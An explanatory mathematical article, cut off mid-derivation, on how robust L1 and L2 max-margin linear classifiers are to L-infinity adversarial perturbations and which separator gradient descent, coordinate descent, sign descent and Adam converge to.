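# L-infinity robustness of L1 and L2 max-margin classifiers when few coordinates carry the signal

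## How far can every input coordinate move before a linear classifier errs?

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the readings in a medical record. The classifier has one weight per number, w = (w₁, …, w_d), and predicts class +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Training means choosing w using examples with known classes.

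If the inputs have more coordinates than there are training examples, many weight vectors usually classify every example correctly, so a training method needs a way to choose among them. The best-known principle is to maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the two predictions to the closest training example. The support vector machine, a standard method since the 1990s, uses Euclidean distance for this, and other distances give different separators.

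An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In much of the research, "slightly" means that every coordinate may move, but none by more than a small amount ε. A Euclidean max-margin separator can keep all its training examples far from the boundary in Euclidean distance and still fail under such a change. The clearest cases are data in which a few coordinates carry the signal and thousands of others carry noise. On such data, a separator that maximises the margin in a different norm can avoid the problem, though on other data its advantage shrinks or reverses.

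### Scores, norms and radii

The correct label y of an input x is either +1 or −1. The classifier's score at x is y w·x, which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every score by ten but changes no prediction, so a score alone doesn't measure robustness. It has to be compared with the size of w, which can be measured in several ways.

The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries, the L2 norm ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. For the vector (3, −4) they are 7, 5 and 4. In d dimensions they always satisfy

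‖w‖∞ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

The last inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to the absolute values of w and a vector of ones. It becomes an equality when all entries of w have the same magnitude. The L1 norm is then √d times the L2 norm, a factor of 28 for a 28-by-28 image and about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. The first two inequalities become equalities when w has only one nonzero entry, so the L1 and L2 norms are equal in that case.

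The same norms measure a perturbation δ, the vector that an attacker adds to x. An L1 limit of ε caps the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, so the attacker may put the whole change into one coordinate or divide it among several. An L-infinity limit of ε lets each coordinate move by up to ε, whatever the others do. The Euclidean length of the perturbation can therefore reach ε√d under the L-infinity limit, compared with at most ε under the L1 limit.

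*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified the L-infinity limit ε by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If two images differ by less than that in every pixel, a classifier should not treat them differently. This argument applies only to very small ε, and researchers routinely use larger values.

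The L-infinity radius of a classifier at a correctly classified point is the largest ε such that changing every coordinate by less than ε cannot flip the prediction. At a misclassified point, the radius is zero. The L2 and L1 radii are defined the same way, but with the change measured in those norms. The training radius is the smallest radius over the training points, and the test radius is the radius at a point not used in training.

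Training data are separable if some w, called a separator, gives every training point a positive score. Every separator has a positive training radius in every norm, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy on new points. Suppose 50 training points each have 1,000 coordinates of pure Gaussian noise, and coin flips decide their labels. With probability 1 the points are linearly independent, so the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution, and that w gives every training point a score of exactly 1. On a fresh point with its own coin-flip label, the same w is right half the time. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that its guarantees cover only the neighbourhood of the training set. Any claim about test radius needs an assumption about where fresh points come from.

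### The worst perturbation

Suppose an attacker may add any δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The new score is

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ.

The first term is the old score, which the attacker cannot change. The second is a sum of d terms, y wⱼ δⱼ, one for each coordinate. Because the L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately, the attacker can minimise each term independently. The smallest possible value of y wⱼ δⱼ is −ε|wⱼ|, which the attacker reaches by setting δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ). This moves each coordinate by the full ε, down if wⱼ has the same sign as y and up if it has the opposite sign.

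Adding up over coordinates, the worst perturbation is δ = −ε y sign(w), and it lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁. The lowest score within reach is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. This stays positive as long as ε is below

L-infinity radius = y w·x / ‖w‖₁.

At this ε, the worst perturbation moves the input onto the boundary w·x = 0, and any larger ε allows a perturbation that moves it across. The formula therefore gives the exact threshold rather than just a bound on it.

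Changing a coordinate with zero weight does not affect the classifier's output, so the attacker can perturb it or leave it alone. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) covers these coordinates by writing the perturbation with a subgradient of the L1 norm, a vector whose jth entry is sign(wⱼ) if wⱼ is nonzero and any number from −1 to 1 otherwise. The choice of these numbers does not affect the radius.

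The worst perturbation subtracts the same pattern, sign(w), from every input in one class and adds it to every input in the other, so it depends on x only through its label.

Goodfellow and colleagues express the same calculation in terms of the average weight. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the sign perturbation changes the weighted sum by εmn, where mn is the L1 norm. The perturbation's L-infinity size does not grow with n, but its effect can grow in proportion to n. They tested this on logistic regression, a common way to train a linear classifier, using MNIST images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The trained classifier made errors on 1.6% of the clean images. After the sign perturbation with ε = 0.25, on pixels running from 0 to 1, it made errors on 99%. By the identity, the L-infinity radius was therefore no more than 0.25 at 99% of those images. A change of a quarter of the pixel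 range is visible, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people still read the altered ones without difficulty.

This explanation is undisputed for linear classifiers. The paper also made the broader claim that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict that claim.

### A worked example

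Suppose a linear classifier has weight 1 on the first of 401 coordinates and weight 0.05 on each of the other 400. An input with label +1 whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other coordinates are all 0 has a score of 1.

The Euclidean length of the weights is √(1 + 400 × 0.0025) = √2. Dividing the score by this length gives an L2 radius of 1/√2, or about 0.707. The L1 norm of the weights is 1 + 400 × 0.05 = 21, and dividing the score by this norm gives an L-infinity radius of 1/21, or about 0.048.

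Lowering every coordinate by 1/21 reduces the score by exactly 1. The first coordinate accounts for 0.048 of that drop. The other 400 coordinates contributed nothing to the original score, but they account for about 95% of the drop, because each lowers the score by 0.0024 and together they lower it by 0.952.

The single-coordinate separator puts weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the rest. Its score at the same input is also 1, and its L1 and L2 norms are both 1, so its L-infinity and L2 radii are both 1. Compared with the first classifier, its L2 radius is larger by a factor of 1.41 and its L-infinity radius by a factor of 21.

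Splitting the small weights more finely widens the gap. If 40,000 weights of 0.005 replace the 400 weights of 0.05, the Euclidean length is still √2 and the L2 radius is still 0.707, but the L1 norm rises to 201 and the L-infinity radius falls to 1/201. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) analyzes the limiting case for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Its predictor has m weights, each equal to 1/√m, so the L2 norm is 1 for every m and the L1 norm is √m. On the data constructed for this predictor, the mean squared error on fresh inputs is 1/m, which goes to zero as m grows, but the error under an L-infinity attack of fixed size grows at least in proportion to m.

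Testing random changes doesn't reveal this vulnerability either. If a coin flip decides whether each coordinate of the 401-coordinate classifier's input moves up or down by 1/21, the changes mostly cancel, and the change in score has mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖₂/21, about 0.067. A drop of 1 would be about fifteen standard deviations from the mean. The worst perturbation also moves every coordinate by 1/21, but the signs of the weights determine the direction of each move. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about training on randomly perturbed inputs, which they found to be a very inefficient protection.

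### Other norms, and the offset

Nothing in the derivation was peculiar to L-infinity except the step that minimised each coordinate separately. For a general norm ‖·‖, the quantity that takes the place of the L1 norm is the dual norm, defined as the largest inner product of w with any vector of norm at most 1:

‖w‖* = max { w·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

Let v attain this maximum. Then −ε y v is a worst perturbation of size ε. It lowers the score by ε‖w‖*, so the radius in that norm is y w·x / ‖w‖*. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual.

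| Limit on the perturbation | Norm of w in the denominator | Worst perturbation of size ε |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | ε on every coordinate, against the sign of its weight |
| L2 | L2 | a step of length ε straight along −y w |
| L1 | L-infinity | all of ε on one coordinate with the largest absolute weight |

Ribeiro and Schön also give the worst perturbation under an Lp limit with 1 < p < ∞. It moves coordinate j in proportion to |wⱼ| raised to the power q/p, where Lq is the dual norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. As p grows, this power tends to zero and the moves approach equal size, as in the L-infinity attack.

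Applying the last row of the table to the worked example gives both classifiers an L1 radius of 1, because the largest weight in each is 1. An attacker who must divide a fixed total perturbation among the coordinates gains nothing from the 400 small weights. Those weights reduce robustness when the attacker can move every coordinate by the full amount at once.

Geometrically, the radius is the distance from x to the plane w·z = 0, in the norm that measures the perturbation. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm to set up the problem of separating two sets of points. *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (Audet, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) notes that others had derived the distance formula earlier in different settings, and that Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use it for linear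 classification. The identity is therefore about fifteen years older than the literature on adversarial examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, still gives it in much the same form, describing the radius of a linear classifier as a margin normalised by the dual norm.

Many classifiers add a constant offset b and predict the sign of w·x + b, so the score becomes y(w·x + b). An attacker who changes x cannot change b, so the worst perturbation and the drop in score it causes are the same as without the offset. The radius is therefore y(w·x + b)/‖w‖*.

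The L-infinity formula can give the wrong radius in two cases. First, researchers often absorb b into the weights by giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, as Faghri and colleagues do in part of their analysis. If the norm then runs over all the weights, the denominator becomes ‖w‖₁ + |b|, as though the attacker could change the constant, and the formula understates the true radius whenever b is not zero. Second, a fixed linear transformation may come before the classifier. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) treats a classifier with weights u acting on projected features Wx, where the denominator is the norm of Wᵀu, the combined weights on the raw input. If one feature is the sum of a thousand pixels, a classifier that puts weight 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest has an L1 norm of 1 on the features but 1,000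 on the raw input.

### The most robust separator, found three ways

So far w was given. Now suppose the training data are separable and ask which separator has the largest training radius. By the identity, this means maximising the ratio of the smallest training score to the dual norm of w. The ratio is awkward to optimise directly, but two easier problems have the same answer. Faghri and colleagues restate the result from earlier work on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and co-authors. For any norm on the perturbations, these problems are equivalent, in the sense that a solution of one yields solutions of the others by rescaling:

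1. Find the separator with the largest training radius.
2. Among all w with ‖w‖* ≤ 1, find the one whose smallest training score is largest.
3. Among all w that give every training point a score of at least 1, find the one with the smallest ‖w‖*.

The second is the maximum-margin problem, the third the minimum-norm problem.

The proof uses only that rescaling w by a positive number leaves its radius unchanged, since the score and the norm scale by the same factor. If m(w) is the smallest training score, then w is a separator exactly when m(w) > 0, and its training radius is m(w)/‖w‖*.

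We can rescale every separator so that ‖w‖* = 1. Its radius is then m(w), and the first problem is to maximise m(w) over vectors of dual norm 1. The second problem also allows shorter vectors, but none of them is optimal, because stretching a vector with ‖w‖* < 1 and m(w) > 0 to norm 1 raises m(w). The two problems therefore have the same best value, and every solution of the second solves the first.

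We can instead rescale every separator so that m(w) = 1. Its radius is then 1/‖w‖*, so the separator with the smallest norm has the largest radius. The third problem also admits vectors with m(w) > 1, but shrinking such a vector until m(w) = 1 lowers its norm, so none of them has the smallest norm. This completes the argument and shows that the largest training radius equals the largest margin, and that both equal 1 divided by the smallest norm. A solution always exists because the second problem maximises a continuous function over a closed and bounded set.

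With an offset the proof is the same, provided b scales along with w and both labels occur in the training data. (If only one label occurs, w = 0 with a suitable b is right everywhere and no perturbation can defeat it.)

For L-infinity perturbations, whose dual is the L1 norm, the optimal separator in the theorem is the L1 max-margin separator, which is the w with the smallest sum of absolute weights among those that give every training point a score of at least 1. No linear separator has a larger training L-infinity radius. For L2 perturbations, the optimal separator is the L2 max-margin separator, also called the hard-margin support vector machine. Few training methods explicitly solve either problem, so which of the two separators a given method reaches has to be determined separately.

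The L2 solution is unique, but the L1 solution may not be. If two coordinates are identical, a total weight of 1 can be split between them in any proportion, including all on one, without changing the scores or the L1 norm. The L2 norm is smallest when the weight is split equally. Because minimizing the L2 norm tends to spread weight over many coordinates, the L2 separator is vulnerable when there are many of them.

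Some authors name a separator after the norm on its weights, as here, and others after the norm that measures distance. Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, observes that minimising the L1 norm of the weights maximises the margin in the ∞-norm, so the "∞-norm margin" there and the L1 margin here belong to the same separator. In that paper, the margin is the full gap between two parallel planes, one on each side of the boundary, so it equals 2/‖w‖₁, twice the training radius.

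Pedroso and Murata (1999), in *Optimisation on support vector machines*, draw the smallest case in which the separators differ. It has two training points in the plane, (0, 1) and (2, 0), with opposite labels, and the classifier has an offset. We label the first point +1. When each separator is scaled so that both points have score 1, the three max-margin separators and their training radii are as follows.

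| Separator | Weights | Offset | L-infinity radius | L2 radius | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 max-margin | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 max-margin | (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| L-infinity max-margin | (−0.67, 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.5 |

Each separator is best in its own column, as the theorem requires. The first puts all its weight on the horizontal coordinate, where the points differ by 2, and ignores the vertical one, where they differ by 1. The third weights both coordinates equally, so its boundary is a 45-degree line. The L2 separator lies between these two.

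For separable data the L1 problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of coordinates. When the classes overlap, one natural substitute is to minimise the total distance of the misclassified points from the plane. Mangasarian showed that a decision version of this problem is NP-complete for the L-infinity distance, so researchers do not expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

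### How much the Euclidean separator can lose

The L2 max-margin separator is not the best one against L-infinity perturbations, but in d dimensions its L-infinity radius on the training data is at least 1/√d times the best possible.

To prove it, let u be the L2 max-margin separator and v the L1 max-margin separator, each scaled so that its smallest training score is 1. Their training L-infinity radii are then 1/‖u‖₁ and 1/‖v‖₁, and the second is the best possible. Three inequalities connect the two norms:

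‖u‖₁ ≤ √d ‖u‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖₁.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from earlier. The second holds because u has the smallest L2 norm of all vectors that give every training point a score of at least 1, and v is such a vector. The third holds because the L2 norm never exceeds the L1 norm. Taking reciprocals gives 1/‖u‖₁ ≥ (1/√d)(1/‖v‖₁), which is the claim. The same argument works with an offset. In the two-point example, the guaranteed fraction is 1/√2, about 0.71, and the L2 separator achieves 0.83.

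The L1 separator can also have a smaller L2 radius on the training data than the L2 separator, but by at most the same factor of √d. Exchanging the roles of the two separators in the bound gives ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖u‖₁ ≤ √d ‖u‖₂.

The loss can approach √d only if all three inequalities in the first chain are nearly tight. The first is tight when the L2 separator spreads its weight evenly over all the coordinates, the second when the L2 and L1 separators have the same Euclidean length, and the third when the L1 separator puts all its weight on a single coordinate. They cannot all be exact when d is 2 or more, because the L2 solution is unique, so equal lengths would force u = v, and no vector is both even and concentrated on one coordinate. Some data sets do come within a constant factor of √d, however. The three conditions describe fairly well what to look for, namely one coordinate that can separate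 the data alone and many others that together allow a separator with a slightly smaller Euclidean norm.

The number of training points also matters. Pedroso and Murata remark that each new point rules out some separators, and that as the remaining set narrows, the max-margin solutions in different norms become more alike. Faghri and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data with 100 coordinates. They drew the inputs from a standard Gaussian, labeled them with a random linear rule, and varied the number of training points from 100 down to about 3. The gap in training radius between the separators widened as the number of points fell. Since d was always 100, the √d bound stayed at 10, and the widening came entirely from the greater freedom that fewer points leave in choosing a separator. The random rule put some weight on all 100 coordinates, so these data did not have just a few informative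 coordinates.

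## Which separator does each training method choose?

Most people train a linear classifier by picking a loss function, which assigns each training point a penalty according to its score, and running an iterative method that lowers the total. The usual choices are the exponential loss, e^(−s) for a score s, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), which is nearly equal to it when s is large. Although neither formula contains a norm or a margin, on separable data the weights approach a max-margin separator, and the norm in which it is optimal depends on the training method. Researchers call this tendency the method's implicit bias. Because the L1 max-margin separator has the largest training L-infinity radius, the implicit bias can determine how fragile a classifier is even when robustness was not a training goal.

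### Why the weights grow while their direction settles

Suppose v separates the training data. Moving any weight vector w a small distance along v raises every training score and so lowers the loss at every training point. The loss therefore has no finite minimizer. Gradient descent with small enough steps still drives the loss toward zero, but every score and the length of w grow to infinity. The growth in length does not affect predictions or radii, which depend only on the direction of w.

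Under the exponential loss, each gradient descent step adds a multiple of

e^(−s₁) y₁x₁ + … + e^(−sₙ) yₙxₙ

to the weights, where sᵢ is the current score of training point i. Points with low scores count for more in this sum, and their dominance increases as the weights grow. If two points have scores 1 and 2, their coefficients differ by a factor of e, about 2.7. Once the weights are ten times as long in the same direction, the scores are 10 and 20 and the factor is e^10, about 22,000. From then on, nearly every update comes from the points with the smallest scores. The weights keep growing without limit, so these updates eventually swamp the starting point and all the early steps. The limiting direction must be a sum of non-negative multiples of yᵢxᵢ over the points with the smallest scores. That is exactly the optimality condition for the L2 max-margin problem, and those points are the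 "support vectors" in the support vector machine's name.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this sketch into a theorem. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the L2 max-margin separator, scaled so that its smallest training score is 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and never grows faster than log log t. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and the step size must be below 2/(βσ²). Here σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs, and β is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, equal to 1/4 for the logistic loss. Below that threshold, neither the step size nor the starting point affects the limit. The theorem needs no uniqueness condition, because the L2 max-margin separator is always unique.

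The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. If w is g times ŵ, the support vectors have score g, so the next step increases g by an amount proportional to e^(−g). As a result, g grows like log t.

The separator that training converges to depends more on the tail of the loss than on its shape elsewhere. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin separator. In their own experiments, neither momentum nor computing each gradient from a random subset of the data visibly changed the limit.

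When the offset b is the weight on an extra constant coordinate, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖₂² + b² instead of ‖w‖₂², so it generally does not converge to the support vector machine. In Pedroso and Murata's two-point example, it approaches the L-infinity max-margin separator instead of the L2 one, which lowers the training L-infinity radius from 0.83 to 0.75.

### Steepest descent in any norm

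Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for its Euclidean length, and measuring length with a different norm gives a different method. For a norm ‖·‖, steepest descent moves along the vector v that minimises ∇L·v + ½‖v‖², where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. With the L1 norm, one optimal step changes only the coordinate whose partial derivative is largest in magnitude, which is coordinate descent. With the L-infinity norm, every coordinate moves the same distance against the sign of its partial derivative, which is sign descent.

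*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a single theorem covering all of these methods. On separable data with the exponential loss, from any starting point, the ratio of the smallest training score to ‖w‖ converges to the largest value any separator can achieve. The step size must stay below both a fixed cap and 1/(B²L), where L is the current loss and B is the largest dual norm of any training input. If only one separator attains the maximum, the direction of w converges to it.

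The proof compares the loss L with the distance w has travelled. Let γ be the largest margin available in the chosen norm, and let u be a separator of norm 1 that attains it. Moving along u raises every score at a rate of at least γ, so L falls at a rate of at least γL. In the steepest direction, L falls at least as fast. With very small steps, −log L therefore rises by at least γ per unit of distance. Each term of the loss is at most L, so the smallest score is at least −log L. The norm of w is at most its starting value plus the distance travelled. As w grows, the ratio of smallest score to norm therefore approaches γ.

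The uniqueness condition matters for the L1 and L-infinity norms, where separators can tie for the maximum margin. Tied separators all have the same training radius, but their accuracy and radii on fresh points can differ. When there is a tie, the theorem does not establish which separator the method approaches, or whether the direction converges.

The three methods choose different separators even when trained on a single point. Suppose the point has label +1, its first coordinate is 1 and its other 400 coordinates are 0.05, and training starts from zero weights. The gradient is always a negative multiple of this input. Gradient descent therefore produces weights proportional to the input, as in the 401-coordinate classifier worked through earlier. Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, so it produces the single-coordinate separator. Sign descent makes all 401 weights equal.

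| Method | One step changes | Separator approached | Perturbation it resists best | L-infinity radius in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | each weight in proportion to its partial derivative | L2 max-margin | L2 | 0.095 |
| Coordinate descent; boosting with small steps | one weight | L1 max-margin | L-infinity | 1 |
| Sign descent; full-batch Adam with a negligible stability constant | all weights by the same amount | L-infinity max-margin | L1 | 0.052 |

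Boosting combines many simple rules, or weak learners, into one weighted vote. Its best-known version, AdaBoost, is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with one coordinate for each weak learner's output. The steps must be small to ensure that the weights converge to the L1 max-margin direction. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that if each step goes all the way to the minimum along its coordinate, the steps can become unboundedly long, and the weights can converge to a direction that does not maximise the L1 margin. The L1 margin also protects only against changes to the weak learners' outputs, and a small change to the raw input may flip many of those outputs at once.

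The table applies only to losses with an exponential tail. With squared loss, gradient descent started at zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, but Gunasekar and colleagues found no comparable rule for other norms. Coordinate descent on squared loss can end at a solution that does not have the smallest L1 norm, even with infinitesimal steps.

### The norm on the weights is not the norm on the attack

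Sign descent, in the last row of the table, protects against perturbations with a small L1 norm. It keeps the largest weight small relative to the scores, which gives the weights a small L-infinity norm, and the L-infinity and L1 norms are dual. A common mistake is to assume that it protects against L-infinity attacks, because it moves all weights by equal amounts and those attacks move all coordinates by equal amounts. Faghri and colleagues state the correct pairing as a corollary of the steepest-descent theorem: coordinate descent for L-infinity attacks, gradient descent for L2 and sign descent for L1. In the example, an attacker with an L1 limit needs a total change of 21 to defeat the sign-descent classifier, compared with 2 for gradient descent and 1 for coordinate descent.

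Against L-infinity perturbations, the worst-case guarantee for sign descent is weaker than the one for gradient descent. Let u be the L-infinity max-margin separator and v the L1 max-margin separator, both scaled to a smallest training score of 1. Then

‖u‖₁ ≤ d‖u‖∞ ≤ d‖v‖∞ ≤ d‖v‖₁,

so the training L-infinity radius of u is at least 1/d times the best possible. The corresponding fraction for the L2 separator was 1/√d. The bound for u cannot be improved in general. If the 400 small entries in the example shrink from 0.05 to zero, the L-infinity radius under gradient descent tends to 1, the best possible, while under sign descent it tends to 1/401. Sign descent gives a coordinate full weight however little that coordinate contributes to the score.

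Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, say that Adam maximises the L-infinity margin, while *Flavors of Margin* (2024) uses a different naming convention and describes the same result as a bias toward the L1 margin. A reader who thinks "L-infinity" refers to the perturbation will wrongly conclude that Adam favours robustness to L-infinity perturbations.

### Adam before and after its stability constant takes over

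Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient. Each step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Implementations add a small stability constant κ, usually 10⁻⁸ by default, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

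Zhang and colleagues set κ to zero and proved that the ratio of the smallest score to ‖w‖∞ converges to its maximum. They assumed that every step uses the full training set, that step sizes decrease to zero but have an infinite sum, that the average of squared gradients discounts old values no faster than the average of gradients does, and that no coordinate of the initial gradient is zero. With any positive κ, the limit is instead the L2 max-margin separator, as Wang and co-authors showed in 2022. This is because the gradients shrink with the loss until κ dominates every denominator, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a rescaled step.

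So a constant of 10⁻⁸ changes the limit, but its practical effect depends on how long the change takes. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) derives this time for small κ. If step sizes fall like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps of order (log 1/κ)². For the default κ, this is about 340 times a constant that depends on the data and settings. But the weights still nearly maximise the L-infinity margin then, and they change direction very slowly. Reaching an L2 margin clearly above that of every L-infinity solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/κ, or exponentially many steps if step sizes fall like 1/t.

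In an early experiment consistent with this, Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes over 16 points in the plane, with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20, and the weights had not converged to the L2 separator. The L-infinity row of the table therefore better describes Adam for any run of ordinary length with small κ. Switching from gradient descent to Adam is not a way to gain L-infinity robustness.

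Adam's result also depends on full-batch training. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, updating on one training point at a time, converges to the L2 max-margin separator. It also proves that Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, keeps its L-infinity bias at any batch size. AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam that divides each update by the square root of the sum of past squared gradients, does not fit in the table. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that these sums stay finite, so the early gradients never lose their influence, and the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and step size.

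### Adding a penalty instead

A practitioner can obtain the L1 separator without relying on an optimizer's bias by minimising the loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖ in the desired norm, here L1. Rosset and co-authors proved in 2004 that, for separable data, the direction of the solution converges to a max-margin separator in the penalty's norm as λ tends to zero.

A small penalty allows long weight vectors. Among vectors of a given large norm R, a direction whose smallest score is m per unit of norm has a loss of roughly e^(−Rm), so the direction with the largest m has the lowest loss. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed positive λ generally does not give a max-margin solution. With an L1 penalty and a large enough λ, the solution is w = 0. Because R grows only like log(1/λ), λ may have to be extremely small before the direction is close to its limit.

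If the penalised problem has a unique solution, every optimizer that solves it finds the same separator. Rosset and colleagues wrote their proof for Lp norms, but Faghri and colleagues observe that it uses only the convexity of the norm, so it also covers less standard norms. They consider the penalised approach to have an advantage over adversarial training because it does not require knowing the largest achievable ε in advance.

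### A test on dense Gaussian data

Faghri and colleagues checked these pairings on the synthetic data described earlier. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent with a line search, sign descent, and explicit L1, L2 and L-infinity penalties, using three random seeds and 10,000 training steps. For each trained classifier, they searched for the largest ε at which attacks on the training points caused no errors. They also computed the margins directly and compared them with solutions from a convex optimization package.

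The results matched the theory. For each kind of attack, one optimizer and one penalty came close to the best possible radius: coordinate descent and the L1 penalty for L-infinity attacks, gradient descent and the L2 penalty for L2 attacks, and sign descent and the L-infinity penalty for L1 attacks. Coordinate descent stopped slightly short of the exact solution because it converged more slowly than gradient descent. The L1 penalty also left a small gap because numerical errors prevented training with a very small λ.

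The experiment used only three seeds, but it was confirming a theorem, and the agreement is convincing for the training radius. The results are not evidence that the L1 separator would do better on new inputs from the same source. The labels depended on all 100 coordinates, but the L1 problem always has a solution with at most as many nonzero weights as there are training points. With 3 training points, that solution has zero weight on at least 97 coordinates.

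### How slowly gradient descent gets there

In the formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), the remainder ρ(t) typically stays bounded while the main term grows like log t, so the direction and the margin both differ from their limits by an amount of order 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log t, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so only halves these errors. The loss falls like 1/t, so it shrinks by a factor of a thousand over the same steps. The separator can therefore still be turning when the loss curve looks flat.

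Validation loss, the loss on points held out from training, is an even worse guide. If the L2 max-margin separator misclassifies even one validation point, the growing weights make that point's score more and more negative, and the validation loss rises in proportion to log t. Someone who stops training when the validation loss starts to rise may do so while the classifier is still improving. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network's validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

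Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) proved in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that the logarithmic rate also occurs outside linear models. Their network has one input x and two neurons, and computes max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂). The training points are x = −1 and x = 1, with opposite labels, so the most robust boundary is at 0 and has radius 1. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent with a small fixed step approaches this boundary from almost every starting point, but after t steps the radius still falls short of 1 by an amount of order exactly 1/ln t.

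Late in training the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is zero only for exceptional starts, while the denominator grows like ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialization. Of these, 2,368 reached a small loss, and in about a tenth of those the numerator settled at 1 or more. In such a run, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the radius within 0.01 of the optimum, which takes about e^100, or 10^43, steps. The standard initialization also sets b₁ and b₂ to zero, so in the successful runs the boundary starts at 0. Gradient descent first pushes it away and then brings it back at the logarithmic rate. All the norms coincide for a one-dimensional input, so the result concerns only speed, not the choice between separators.

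Two changes to gradient descent make linear classifiers approach the L2 max-margin separator faster. Dividing each gradient step by the current loss reduces the margin error to order 1/t after t steps, and a variant that repeatedly rescales the weights makes the error shrink exponentially. Where that separator is fragile to L-infinity perturbations, both changes produce the fragile classifier sooner.

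Stopping early does not produce the L1 separator either. When gradient descent starts from zero weights, its first step counts all training points equally, making w proportional to the sum of the yᵢxᵢ. Later steps put relatively more weight on the support vectors. At every stage w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a coordinate that contains only noise still receives some weight unless its contributions cancel.

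## What does the L2 max-margin separator do with one clean coordinate and thousands of noisy ones?

Gradient descent leaves a small weight on each noise coordinate. These weights are harmless individually, but ten thousand of them together may not be. Their combined effect is easiest to calculate when a single coordinate carries all the information.

In the signal-plus-noise model, an input has D + 1 coordinates. The first equals ay, where y is the label and a is a positive constant, so its sign always gives the correct label. The other D are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The number of training points, n, is much smaller than D.

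The single-coordinate separator, e1, has a score of a at every input and an L1 norm of 1, so its L-infinity radius is a at every training point and every fresh point. This makes it a natural benchmark, and it remains one if the first coordinate is noisy too. For two Gaussian classes, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier against L-infinity attacks of size ε by moving every entry of the class mean toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. If the mean has one nonzero entry a, the classes are equally common and ε is below a, this classifier is a multiple of e1.

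### Deriving the weights

The L2 max-margin separator has the form w = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ, where each multiplier αᵢ is nonnegative and is zero unless point i is a support vector. Suppose for now that every training point is a support vector. Then every score equals 1, which gives n equations for the n multipliers.

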